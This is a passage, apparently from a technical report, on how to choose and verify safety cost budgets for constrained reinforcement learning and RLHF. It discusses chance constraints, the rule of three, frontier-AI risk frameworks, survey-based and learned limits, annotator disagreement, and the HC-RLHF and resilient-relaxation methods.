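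Another way to protect each event is to limit the probability that it goes badly. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) requires P(C ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ for every decision, where τ is the highest acceptable value of the cost C and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. This constraint matters most when stronger actions also have less predictable results, as with drug doses.

Suppose the full dose has an average toxicity of 1, exactly equal to τ, and the results vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. A limit on the average permits the full dose, although about half of patients would exceed the safe level. With δ at 1%, Dragazis and Pacchiano's formula for a safe dose gives

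dose effect ≤ 1/(1 + 0.5 · √(2 ln 100)) ≈ 0.40.

The patient may receive only enough of the drug to produce 40% of the full effect. Somebody still has to choose δ, and a 1% chance of poisoning may be acceptable for a cancer drug but not for a headache pill.

### The rule of three

Strict limits are hard to verify because the events are so rare. Suppose an accident happens with probability p in each trial, and trials are independent. The chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need enough accident-free trials to make this chance at most 5%:

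(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

n ≥ 3/p.

This is the rule of three. It also means that after n trials without an accident, the highest plausible rate is about 3/n, so a thousand clean episodes show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. If one accident occurs, testers need about 4.7/p trials in total to reach the same confidence.

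| Limit | Accident-free operation needed |
|---|---|
| Robot arm, deaths: 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | 60 million hours |
| Robot arm, collisions: 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour | 6,000 hours |
| Aircraft, one type of catastrophic failure: 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours |

A single robot would need almost 7,000 years to demonstrate the first limit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to demonstrate the aircraft limit. Counting collisions instead of deaths makes the robot test practical, since it takes 6,000 hours, or 250 days running continuously, and much less time with many simulators in parallel. A simulated result applies only to the simulator's version of the workplace, however, and still depends on how often collisions kill.

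Aircraft engineers get around the problem by calculating the overall failure rate from the failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. This calculation wouldn't work for two copies of the same neural network, because they would tend to fail together.

### Acceptable risk for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to choose and justify their own risk thresholds, and sets no numerical limit on harm itself. The code is voluntary and helps companies show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each major risk, such as help with making biological weapons. The tiers must be based at least partly on what a model can do, and at least one must be beyond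 the model's present level. The company must then justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, include a safety margin, and proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable.

Unlike that test, another part of the Code compares a new model with models already on the market. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities. The company can then skip some requirements, including evaluation by independent outsiders. The reference can be a model released before the Code was published, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This resembles the French railway rule, but many older AI models have a much shorter safety record than a railway.

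Developers' own frameworks have included more direct comparisons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards once a model reached a "High" level of dangerous capability, but allowed OpenAI to relax them if another developer released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm this, announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which excluded dangers that other tools already made possible.

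The rationale for such clauses is that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. But each release can change the comparison for the next. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can relax its own and still be slightly safer, and a third can then compare itself with both. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it depends on the company's estimate of how much one more model adds to that risk. By contrast, HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the public doesn't rise when a neighbouring factory becomes more dangerous.

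## What changes when people are asked what they would accept?

A limit can also come from the people who would bear the risk. Pedestrians might not agree to share a pavement with a robot even if it matched a human crash rate or fell within an official risk band. Researchers have long disagreed about how to find out what people would accept. In 1969, Chauncey Starr, an engineer at UCLA, tried to infer acceptable risk from what people already tolerated. In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly what they would accept. Machine-learning researchers now use versions of both approaches. Some infer limits from how experts behave, and others from people's judgments of a system's behavior.

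### Starr's accident records

Starr's approach is known as revealed preferences. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, set out the two assumptions behind it: that national accident records show consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict future choices. Starr estimated the risks and benefits of activities such as driving, flying and using electricity, and drew three tentative conclusions:

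- people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones;
- the risk of dying from disease seems to be a yardstick for other risks;
- acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.

Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to the same data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary ones, the power was about six, but that curve was fitted to three points because Starr had assigned no benefit to the fourth, natural hazards. The two curves cross, so the ratio between them is not a constant such as 1,000.

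The estimates of benefit were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, based on how much national income might fall without it. Otway and Cohen estimated about $100 from the industry's share of national output. Under a cube rule, a tenfold difference in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000.

A more basic problem is that the method treats the present level of risk as one that people have accepted. Accident records show how dangerous driving was, but not how dangerous drivers thought it was or whether they had another way to get to work. Starr noted that car travel became more common as it became safer, and thought the level of risk it finally reached probably reflected society's judgment. Otway and Cohen pointed out that disposable income grew about fourfold while participation in car travel grew about sevenfold, so many people may have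 started driving simply because they could afford a car.

The biologist Joshua Lederberg wrote in a newspaper column that Starr was using deaths from fossil-fuel power as a target for nuclear plants. In a letter from UCLA (1970), Starr replied that he had only described the balance society already struck between benefit and risk, and had made no attempt to "establish or advocate social value criteria." Others can easily turn such a description into a limit, as they did with the budget of 25 in robotics.

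### Fischhoff's questions

Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon whether each of 30 activities and technologies could be riskier, was acceptable as it was, or was too risky. Anyone who answered "too risky" also said how many times safer the activity would have to be. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where more safety would not be worth the cost of achieving it. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 American participants and almost the same wording (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

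In 1978, half of all judgments were that an activity should be safer. By 2013 this had fallen to 25.8%, while 66.4% were that the present risk was acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber think this is probably mainly because many of the activities had become safer. American deaths from firearms, for example, fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. If so, people's limits may have stayed the same while the risks fell towards them, as we would expect if the limits were an external threshold. But the two groups of participants were also very different. Fischhoff and colleagues described the 1978 group as generally liberal and environmentally minded, so its members may have been stricter to begin with.

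Before giving their limits, some participants in 2013 rated the risks of all 30 activities and the rest rated the benefits. The table shows each group's average answers for some of the activities. A factor below 1 means people would accept more risk than there is now. Risk ratings are relative to the activity each person thought least risky, which scored 10.

| Activity | Perceived risk | Times safer, people who rated risks | Times safer, people who rated benefits |
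|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Smoking | 56 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Police work | 54 | 12.4 | 14.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Skiing | 29 | 12.1 | 7.1 |

These answers seem to reflect more than how much harm participants would accept. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item on the list but on average wanted almost no reduction in that risk, while they wanted skiing to be many times safer. The wording may explain part of this. Participants read that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action, such as a law to restrict the activity, so someone who opposes gun laws might choose "acceptable" even if they were unhappy with the number of deaths.

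The averages can also hide very different opinions. They are geometric means, in which everyone who accepts the present risk counts as 1. The average of 7.9 for motor vehicles could have come from a group in which half accepted the present risk and the other half gave a typical answer of about 62 times safer.

People also disagreed about the order. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, agreement about how much safer each activity should be was 0.50 in 1978 but only 0.21 and 0.28 in the two groups in 2013. The 2013 figures correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.25 between two people's rankings. In 1978, people also accepted somewhat higher risks from activities they considered more beneficial, which fits the direction of Starr's cube rule. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relationship.

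Fischhoff's method avoids treating present risks as accepted, but present risks still enter through the form of the answer. If people want an activity to be F times safer, the limit is

d = C_now / F,

where C_now is the present level of harm. This is the fraction rule with α = 1/F. For motor vehicles, α is 13% in one group and 21% in the other. The important difference from a default-based threshold is that people choose the fraction themselves and know what the activity is. They can ask for a larger reduction if the present harm is worse, whereas a fixed rule of one half can't.

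The answers for motor vehicles can be compared with the record of driverless cars, although participants were judging the risk of death from ordinary traffic. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 5.6 times lower than its human benchmark. That would be enough for the group that had rated benefits but not for the group that had rated risks.

### Learning a limit from judgments

A survey can produce a number, but some limits are hard to put into words. A passenger may know that a car's lane change felt dangerous without being able to name the distance or speed that made it so. The method that Li and colleagues propose tries to learn such limits from examples:

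1. Record a system's attempts at a task and show them to people in pairs.
2. For each pair, ask which attempt is preferable on safety grounds, and whether each one is safe or unsafe.
3. Train a cost model to predict the answers, with a score of 0 marking the border between safe and unsafe.
4. Train the system to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average score at or below 0.
5. From time to time, collect answers about its latest attempts and update the cost model.

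Safe RLHF learns its cost model from the same kinds of answers. Li and colleagues argue that such a model can rank attempts correctly and still underestimate the average cost, because a few attempts go very badly. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle may land among several others and hit those too. Suppose nine attempts cost 10 each and a tenth costs 200. The average is 29, which breaks a limit of 20. A cost model that gives the tenth attempt a score equivalent to 60 still ranks all ten correctly, but puts the average at 15, so the policy appears safe.

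Their remedy is a "dead zone" above the border. The usual training formula pushes the scores of unsafe attempts above 0, and theirs pushes them above a positive number δ. For an unsafe attempt that currently scores 0, setting δ to 1 increases the upward push from 0.50 to 0.73. The stronger push raises the scores of unsafe attempts, which raises the estimated average. During the robot's training, the algorithm adjusts δ so that the share of attempts the cost model classifies as unsafe matches the share labelled unsafe.

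The table shows how much true cost the robots incurred after training. The robots in the first column of results trained with the true cost and budget, and the others had to learn both from answers.

| Task | Intended budget | True cost and budget known | Learned, no dead zone | Learned, with dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
| Walker | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
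| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 |
| Reaching a goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Pushing a box | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Pressing a button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

Without the dead zone, the robots went over budget on five of the six tasks, by as much as 35%. With it, they met every budget but sometimes scored lower. The box-pushing robot scored 3.20, compared with 4.77 for the one given the true cost. The button task also shows that a cost model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will keep a robot within budget. The model without a dead zone classified 82% of attempts correctly, compared with 80% for the model with one, but the robot without the dead zone went 27% over budget.

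In these robot experiments, however, a program rather than people answered the questions, up to 20,000 per method. It used the true cost and a budget that Li and colleagues had already chosen. This is a sensible way to check whether a method can recover a known limit, but it doesn't show that people have a consistent limit to recover. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes answers without errors or contradictions.

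A small test did use human answers, with a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, trained on the Safe RLHF data. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the results. The new method had a win rate of 82.1% for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and the two were almost level on helpfulness. The test had no independently known limit, so it can't show whether the language model ended up as safe as the annotators wanted.

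### What the answers leave open

Comparisons alone provide no zero point, so the method also needs safe and unsafe labels. How precisely those labels locate the border depends on the examples people see. If people call an attempt with 12 collisions safe and one with 30 unsafe, and see nothing in between, the limit could be anywhere from 12 to 29.

The labels also don't show how many unsafe attempts people would accept. Each label applies an event limit to one attempt, but Li and colleagues use the same border as a cost budget for the average, where safe attempts can offset unsafe ones. Someone has to ask people about the number separately, for instance by showing them the record of 100 trips and asking whether it is acceptable as a whole.

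Judging examples also works badly for rare disasters. If an accident happens once in a million attempts, a random sample of 20,000 has only about a 2% chance of containing one. Engineers can stage such accidents in a simulator, but people will nearly always label them "unsafe", and watching an accident doesn't help anyone answer the harder question of whether one in a million is rare enough.

### Learning from what experts do

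Inverse constrained reinforcement learning instead infers limits from demonstrations, by finding constraints that would explain why an expert passed up reward. Li and colleagues trace an early version to Scobee and Sastry (2020).

Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every second a delivery takes. The quickest route crosses a lawn and takes 40 seconds, but human couriers always follow a path that takes 60. A policy optimized only for the reward would cross the lawn. The couriers give up 20 points on every trip, so the algorithm infers that the lawn is off limits.

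This inference depends on knowing what the couriers were trying to achieve. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) points out that such methods assume access to the task reward behind the demonstrations. If the couriers earn an hourly wage and like the longer walk, the algorithm infers a rule that doesn't exist. It also learns nothing about a pond that neither the couriers nor a reward-seeking robot would go near. The algorithm can detect a constraint only where the expert departs from what an unconstrained policy would do, so a mistake in predicting that policy can become a mistake in the inferred constraint.

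A collision limit learned from demonstrations is in effect a human benchmark, since it reflects the number of collisions the couriers have, not the number people would accept. Demonstrations are better suited to finding rules that experts follow but can't state, such as keeping off the lawn.

### When people disagree

Lin and Brown study groups of people who want different things from a system but share the same rules about safety. They describe each person's reward as

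r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a),

where s is the situation, a is the action and z stands for the person. The shared part is −K for an unsafe action and 0 for any other. If K is large enough, everyone prefers every safe attempt to every unsafe one, whatever their other goals. For example, if an attempt has 100 steps and personal goals can add or subtract at most one point per step, two attempts can differ by at most 200 points on those goals. A penalty above 200 for a single unsafe step therefore always decides the matter. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from such a group would also rank every safe attempt above every unsafe one.

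The same model learns other preferences along with the safety rule, especially those of whoever answers most often. In one experiment, people disagreed about which way a simulated cheetah should run, and those who preferred forwards supplied ten times as much data as the rest. The learned reward favored safe movement, as intended, but also overrated running forwards. Lin and Brown prove that once one group's share of the answers is large enough, the model's ranking matches that group's completely. With ten possible attempts, the share that guarantees this is between 50% and 90%, depending on how strongly the group's ranking conflicts with the others. They propose learning a separate skill from each pattern of preferences and letting the system combine the skills for a new task. Since every skill avoids what all the users consider unsafe, combinations usually do too.

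But people may disagree about safety itself. In an invented example, five people watch a delivery robot pass at different speeds, and each gives the highest speed they find comfortable: 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5 metres per second.

| Rule for combining the answers | Speed limit (m/s) | People whose limit it respects | Kinetic energy compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.3 | 5 | 1 |
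| Median | 0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 0.76 | 2 | 6.4 |
| Maximum | 1.5 | 1 | 25 |

If "unsafe" means what all five people agree is unsafe, only speeds above 1.5 are unsafe. A shared rule in Lin and Brown's sense would therefore use the most permissive person's limit and let a robot pass the other four faster than they want. If "safe" means what all five agree is safe, the limit is 0.3. Adding people to the group can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum, so in a large survey one unusual person could set either of them.

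The median is much harder to shift than the mean. If the boldest person says 5 metres per second instead of 1.5, the mean nearly doubles to 1.46, but the median stays at 0.6. That makes the median a reasonable choice for a decision that everyone has to share. It is less suitable when the risk falls mostly on a few people. The two most cautious people might be frail, and a majority that could easily step out of the way would then set their limit. Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks is useful here, even if his factor of 1,000 is not, because pedestrians can't choose which robots pass them in the way that passengers who dislike a fast robot taxi can choose a slower one.

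An engineer who trains one cost model on everyone's labels may pick one of these rules without noticing. If each person labels every speed once, a model trained only on those labels gives a speed a score of 0 when half its labels are "safe", so its limit is the median. If the boldest person supplies ten times as many labels as each of the others, 10 of every 14 labels come from that person and the limit rises to 1.5.

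A dead zone changes the rule too. At the border, the pull of the "safe" labels must balance the stronger push of the "unsafe" ones:

p · ½ = (1 − p) · σ(δ),

where p is the share of people who call the speed safe and σ is the function that turns scores into probabilities. With δ at 1, about 59% have to call a speed safe, and the limit in the example is still 0.6. With δ at 2, a setting that Li and colleagues also tried, the required share is 64% and the limit drops to 0.5. They introduced δ to correct the cost model's estimate of rare, severe harm, but when people disagree it also affects whose opinion prevails.

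### Questions and examples that shift the answer

People's answers can depend on what they were asked just before. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, people who had just rated risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer, while those who had just rated benefits wanted them to be 4.7 times safer, so the first group's limit on risk was 40% lower. This may be chance, since the groups had only 33 and 42 members, and the average difference across all 30 activities was not statistically significant. But shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. For example, people who had rated benefits were more lenient about skiing but stricter about mountain climbing.

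The examples that people see may matter more. Suppose a team asks volunteers to label clips of an unconstrained humanoid robot that speeds for between 900 and 1,000 steps in every attempt. Volunteers who apply a firm standard will label every clip unsafe, so the team will learn only that the limit is below 900. Others may assume that some clips must be acceptable and label the mildest ones safe. If they put the border in the middle of the clips, the learned limit will be about 950 steps, which is almost as high as the robot's default and much looser than the 50% rule. The optimizer's default behavior would then have set the limit through the data, even though nobody used a formula. The anchoring experiments with jurors and judges make this a reasonable worry, though they didn't involve clips of robots.

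Li and colleagues' experiments largely avoid the problem because their first examples came from a robot trained with the true cost, so the clips probably included many close to the intended limit. A real project couldn't copy this, because a team that doesn't yet know the limit can't train such a robot.

It can get closer by repeating the process. After the first round of labels, the robot becomes safer, people label its new attempts, and the examples move away from the default. Li and colleagues' method updates its cost model this way. In the goal task, with a budget of 20, the robot's cost was 22.70 when the cost model was trained only on the first set of examples, and 18.50 when the model was updated with answers about newer attempts. Repeating the process only helps if the first labels are strict enough to change the robot's behavior. If volunteers accepted 950 steps of speeding, the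 second set of clips would be much like the first.

A better safeguard is to choose examples without relying on any one policy. The team can include clips of a robot that never speeds, along with clips at evenly spaced speeds up to the worst case, and tell volunteers that all of the clips may be safe or all unsafe. It can also test whether the choice of examples affects the limit by showing two groups the same ten clips, mixed with mild examples for one group and severe examples for the other. Any difference between the limits the two groups set measures that effect.

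Defenders of revealed preferences could add that survey respondents don't have to live with the consequences of their answers. Someone who demands a robot that never comes near people may still order from the company with the fastest delivery. Otway and Cohen see an advantage in Starr's approach because it deals with real decisions rather than artificial laboratory conditions. A survey can bring answers closer to real choices by stating the drawbacks of each option, such as deliveries that take ten minutes longer when the robot has to move at 0.3 metres per second. But engineers get these figures from the reward-versus-budget curve, so they have to train robots under several limits before they can ask the question properly.

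## What do the four methods give for the same system, and how can they be combined?

The four methods give very different speed limits for a walking humanoid robot, and the highest in the table is more than nine times the lowest. The table also shows kinetic energy as a multiple of its value at the lowest speed, which roughly indicates how much harder the robot would hit someone.

| Source of the limit | Speed (m/s) | Relative kinetic energy | Time to walk 100 m |
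|---|---|---|---|
| Default-based, earlier version | 2.35 | 88 | 43 s |
| Default-based, current version | 1.41 | 32 | 71 s |
| Human walking speed | about 1.4 | 31 | 71 s |
| Comfort: a real humanoid approaching seated people | 0.4 | 2.6 | 250 s |
| Regulation: "reduced speed" for industrial robots | 0.25 | 1 | 400 s |

The default-based limits come from Safety-Gymnasium, which sets them at half the top speed of an unconstrained robot. None of these figures is a recommendation for a real product, since the simulated humanoid walks on an empty plane with nobody to bump into and nothing to carry. The comparison still shows why limits for the same machine can differ so much.

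Half the top speed comes from a single training run, so the current figure matches human walking speed only by coincidence. Human walking speed is based on people, who are softer than a metal robot and better at getting out of the way. The 0.25 figure protects a technician standing beside an industrial robot arm.

No current standard fits this robot well. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 excludes applications on mobile platforms and service robots that interact with the public. Existing industrial standards also don't address robots that actively keep their balance, according to a proposal shared by MTA, a British manufacturing-technology association. In June 2026, ISO had a committee draft of a standard for such robots, but it covered only industrial use.

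The comfort figure is the weakest of the four. In *CALM* (2026), a Booster T1 humanoid walked towards seated people with its arms in different positions. The researchers fixed its speed at 0.4 metres per second because they thought that suitable for a test, and did not measure what speed people would accept. *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) found that people wanted more distance from a faster robot, in an experiment with 30 people and speeds from 0.25 to 0.75 metres per second. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) found that pedestrians were less comfortable with two self-driving programs than with a remote-controlled robot, probably because the programs moved it less smoothly.

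Distance explains part of the spread. One way to meet the industrial standard is to slow down as a person gets closer, so that the robot can always stop in time. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) lists the quantities involved. If the robot moves at speed v towards a person who approaches at speed v_h, the gap S between them must be at least

v_h · (T + v/a) + v · T + v²/(2a) + C,

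where T is the robot's reaction time, a is its braking rate and C allows for errors in its sensors. The first term is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped, and the next two are how far the robot travels. Suppose the person walks at 1.4 metres per second, the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and C is 0.1 metres. The robot may then move at 1.5 metres per second when the gap is 2 metres, at 0.77 when it is 1 metre and at 0.30 when it is half a metre. A limit close to walking speed and one close to 0.25 can therefore both be right for the same robot at different distances. Engineers can build this into training by recording a cost whenever the robot exceeds the speed allowed at its current distance.

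If the robot may touch people, the permitted speed also depends on which part of the robot touches them. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that this speed is proportional to the contact area, because pain depends on pressure. A humanoid carrying a tool with half the contact area of its hand would have to move half as fast.

### The four methods side by side

| Method | Data needed | Does the limit move with the optimizer? | Sure to bind and be feasible? | Who decides | Typical failure |
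|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-based | A training run on reward alone | Yes, unless someone freezes it | Binds for that optimizer; feasible for certain only under the range rule | The researcher who picks the fraction, reward and optimizer | A more dangerous default earns a looser limit |
| Human performance | Counts of harm and activity for comparable people | No | Neither | Whoever picks the comparison group | The figure changes several-fold with the group or place |
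| Regulation | An official limit and a way to convert it into a cost | No | Neither | A public body | The rule was written for a different kind of system |
| Stated preferences | Answers from people who would bear the risk | Only through the examples people see | Neither | The people asked, and whoever combines their answers | Answers shift with the wording and examples |

A developer who uses an external threshold won't know whether the limit binds, or whether any policy can meet it, until they train the system. This is a good reason to keep the unconstrained run.

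### Using the unconstrained run without letting it choose the limit

The methods can be combined in the following procedure:

1. Choose a cost budget from outside, and record the number and the reasons for it before anyone sees the unconstrained results. This reduces the risk of anchoring.
2. Train a policy on reward alone and measure the default cost, C_u.
3. Train a policy to minimise cost and measure the minimum cost, C_min.
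4. Compare the budget with both, and then train, monitor or redesign.
5. Test the finished policy on new cases before releasing it.
6. If the optimizer or the robot changes, repeat the measurements but keep the budget.

If several external limits apply to the same harm, the policy has to meet all of them, so it has to stay within the lowest one. But each limit has to suit the system. Using the lowest figure in the humanoid table, for example, would mean applying a rule for fenced-off robot arms to a robot in a corridor.

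The delivery robot from earlier sections shows one possible outcome of step 4. Human couriers have 4 collisions per 1,000 trips, so the budget is 4. The robot can't avoid 3 collisions (C_min). If it has 40 when unconstrained (C_u), the budget lies between the two values, so the engineers train with the constraint and the robot has to cut its collisions by 90%. If it had only 10 when unconstrained, it would have to cut them by 60%, but the permitted harm would be the same.

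If the default is 3.5, the budget is above C_u, so the constraint has no effect and leaving it in place does no harm. The robot still needs monitoring because the 3.5 may come from a simulator with fewer children and cyclists than real streets, and a later update could raise that number.

If the couriers had only 2 collisions, the budget would be below C_min. The engineers could redesign the robot with better sensors, restrict it to quiet streets with fewer unavoidable collisions, or decide not to deploy it. Raising the budget to 3 because the robot can't do better would base the limit on the robot's abilities rather than on how much harm is acceptable. The engineers should also check the estimate of C_min, because a training algorithm may miss the safest policy and make a feasible budget look impossible.

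C_min can also make a budget look easier to meet than it is. The humanoid can meet any speed limit by standing still, but a robot that only stands still isn't useful. Engineers therefore need to decide how much reward makes the robot useful, then find the lowest cost at which a policy can earn it, which is the point on the reward-versus-budget curve where R*(d) reaches the required reward. A policy can meet a budget between C_min and that point only by earning too little reward to be useful.

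Developers should report the curve, or at least several points on it, along with the chosen budget. Suppose a budget of 4 collisions allows 95% of parcels to arrive on time, and a budget of 3.2 allows 94%. Most people would probably choose the lower budget, even though the robot was already as safe as human couriers at 4. The curve also shows when a slightly looser budget would make a large difference, which gives the people who set the budget a reason to reconsider it.

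### One policy for many budgets

Tracing the curve is expensive if every point needs its own training run. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, train a single policy that takes the budget as an input, so that a user can change the budget without retraining. Their method learns from existing records, in three steps:

1. Ignore reward and estimate the lowest future cost that is possible from each situation and after each action.
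2. Add a remaining budget to the information the policy receives, and rule out any action whose lowest possible future cost exceeds it.
3. Train the policy to earn as much reward as it can with the remaining actions.

The first step also estimates C_min, the lowest possible future cost averaged over all starting situations. The method's safety guarantee holds only if the budget is at least C_min.

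Simply subtracting each cost from the budget doesn't work when chance affects the result. Suppose 10 units remain and the policy is considering an action with a lowest expected future cost of 7. The action is allowed, with 3 units to spare. It may lead with equal probability to a situation where the lowest expected cost is 12 or to one where it is 2. In the worse case, a policy with 10 units left would have no permitted action. Brahmanage and Kumar instead set the new budget to the lowest expected cost in the new situation plus the spare 3 units, which gives 15 or 5. The average is still 10, so good luck pays for bad luck and the expected cost stays within the original budget. (The full formula also adjusts for discounting.)

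Across three groups of benchmark tasks, 38 in total, the method used an average of 57%, 67% and 81% of its budget. An older method, CDT, earned more reward in the first two groups but exceeded the budget by an average of 6% and 4%. Because the new method leaves some of its budget unused, a curve drawn from its results would probably understate the reward available at each budget.

A test with shipping records from the Singapore Strait compared trained policies with the ships' crews. Brahmanage and Kumar's policy completed 88% of its voyages and had a close-encounter rate of 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the crews. Another method had a rate of 0.11 but never completed a voyage, so its low rate is weak evidence of how safe a useful policy could be.

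An adjustable budget also creates a risk, because an operator who wants faster deliveries could raise it after release. Whoever sets the original limit should control who can change the budget.

### A safety test that a model can fail

Training to a budget doesn't guarantee that the finished policy meets it, as the humanoids that ended up at more than twice their budget showed. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test for language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts and trains on the others, with a stricter constraint than the real one so that the model has a better chance of passing. The model then answers the reserved prompts, a cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

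U = average score + t · s/√m.

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, m is the number of prompts, and t depends on the required confidence (about 1.28 for 90%). If U is within the budget, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the budget is 0 and a model has an average score of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 reserved prompts, U is about −0.1 and the model passes. With only 100, U is about 0.45 and the same model fails, because there is too little evidence that its true average is below 0.

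Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a small Qwen model at 90% confidence, and it never returned a model that broke the limit. If it failed 10% of the time, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence for the guarantee. But the runs resampled their training data, so they weren't fully independent. In another experiment, with a Llama model and one run per setting, HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the last two.

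The extra caution didn't make the Llama model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers for helpfulness 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times, with 15 ties. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF 46 times and Safe RLHF 29 times.

The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, not actual harm. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, so a limit of 0 doesn't correspond to any agreed level of safety. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the reserved prompts, which may not hold once people start looking for ways around the model's refusals.

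Developers can also misuse the test by testing many models until one passes. If they try ten unsafe models, each with a 10% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass about 65% of the time. Developers who test repeatedly therefore need fresh prompts and a stricter confidence level. If the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", going back to the previous model is safe only if that model meets the limit.

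The same test works for robots if engineers replace prompts with episodes, but it is unsuitable for rare accidents. If a robot has no accidents in 1,000 episodes, the average and standard deviation are both zero, so U is too, which would suggest that accidents are impossible. The rule of three gives a more sensible upper bound of about 0.3%.

### Relaxing a limit that is costly to meet

Some methods adjust the limit during training. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, start from a desired limit and relax it if meeting it would hurt performance too much. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to policies. In this report's notation, the problem becomes

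maximise J_R(π) − h(u) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d₀ + u,

where d₀ is the original budget, u is the amount of relaxation and h(u) is a penalty that the designer chooses. Training settles where a little more relaxation would add as much penalty as reward, so h′(u) = λ. With the common choice h(u) = (β/2)u², the relaxation is u = λ/β, as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives.

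The designer controls how firm the limit is through β. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which uses this kind of relaxation to fine-tune language models, notes that a smaller β allows larger relaxations and an infinite β restores the original limit. Hounie and colleagues point out that the method becomes unconstrained training when there is no penalty.

This does let the default back in. The multiplier λ is the slope of the reward-versus-budget curve, which depends on the optimizer and falls to zero at C_u. Suppose the slope falls in a straight line, so that λ = a(C_u − d), where a is a constant. Substituting this into u = λ/β gives a final budget of

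d = d₀ + w(C_u − d₀), where w = a/(a + β).

This is the range rule with the external limit in place of C_min. If β equals a, the delivery robot's budget of 4 collisions rises to 7 for a default of 10 and to 22 for a default of 40. If β is nine times a, the budgets are 4.6 and 7.6, so a high penalty weakens the influence of the default but doesn't remove it.

A fixed penalty p per unit of relaxation gives the margin rule, d = C_u − p/a, as long as this is above d₀. Capping the multiplier λ has a similar effect, and *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows the equivalence for limits that apply to individual examples. Engineers who cap λ to keep training stable may therefore be loosening a safety limit without realising it.

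Relaxation can also shift harm onto particular people. In one experiment, Hounie and colleagues trained an image classifier on data from many clients and limited how much worse than average it could perform for any of them. The method relaxed the limit most for clients with many images from rare classes. They ranked clients by accuracy and compared each position in the ranking with the same position under fixed limits. Accuracy rose at 77% to 94% of positions, by at most 4.8 percentage points, but fell by as much as 23.3 points at the worst-affected position. A delivery robot trained this way might protect wheelchair users least if going around them took the most time.

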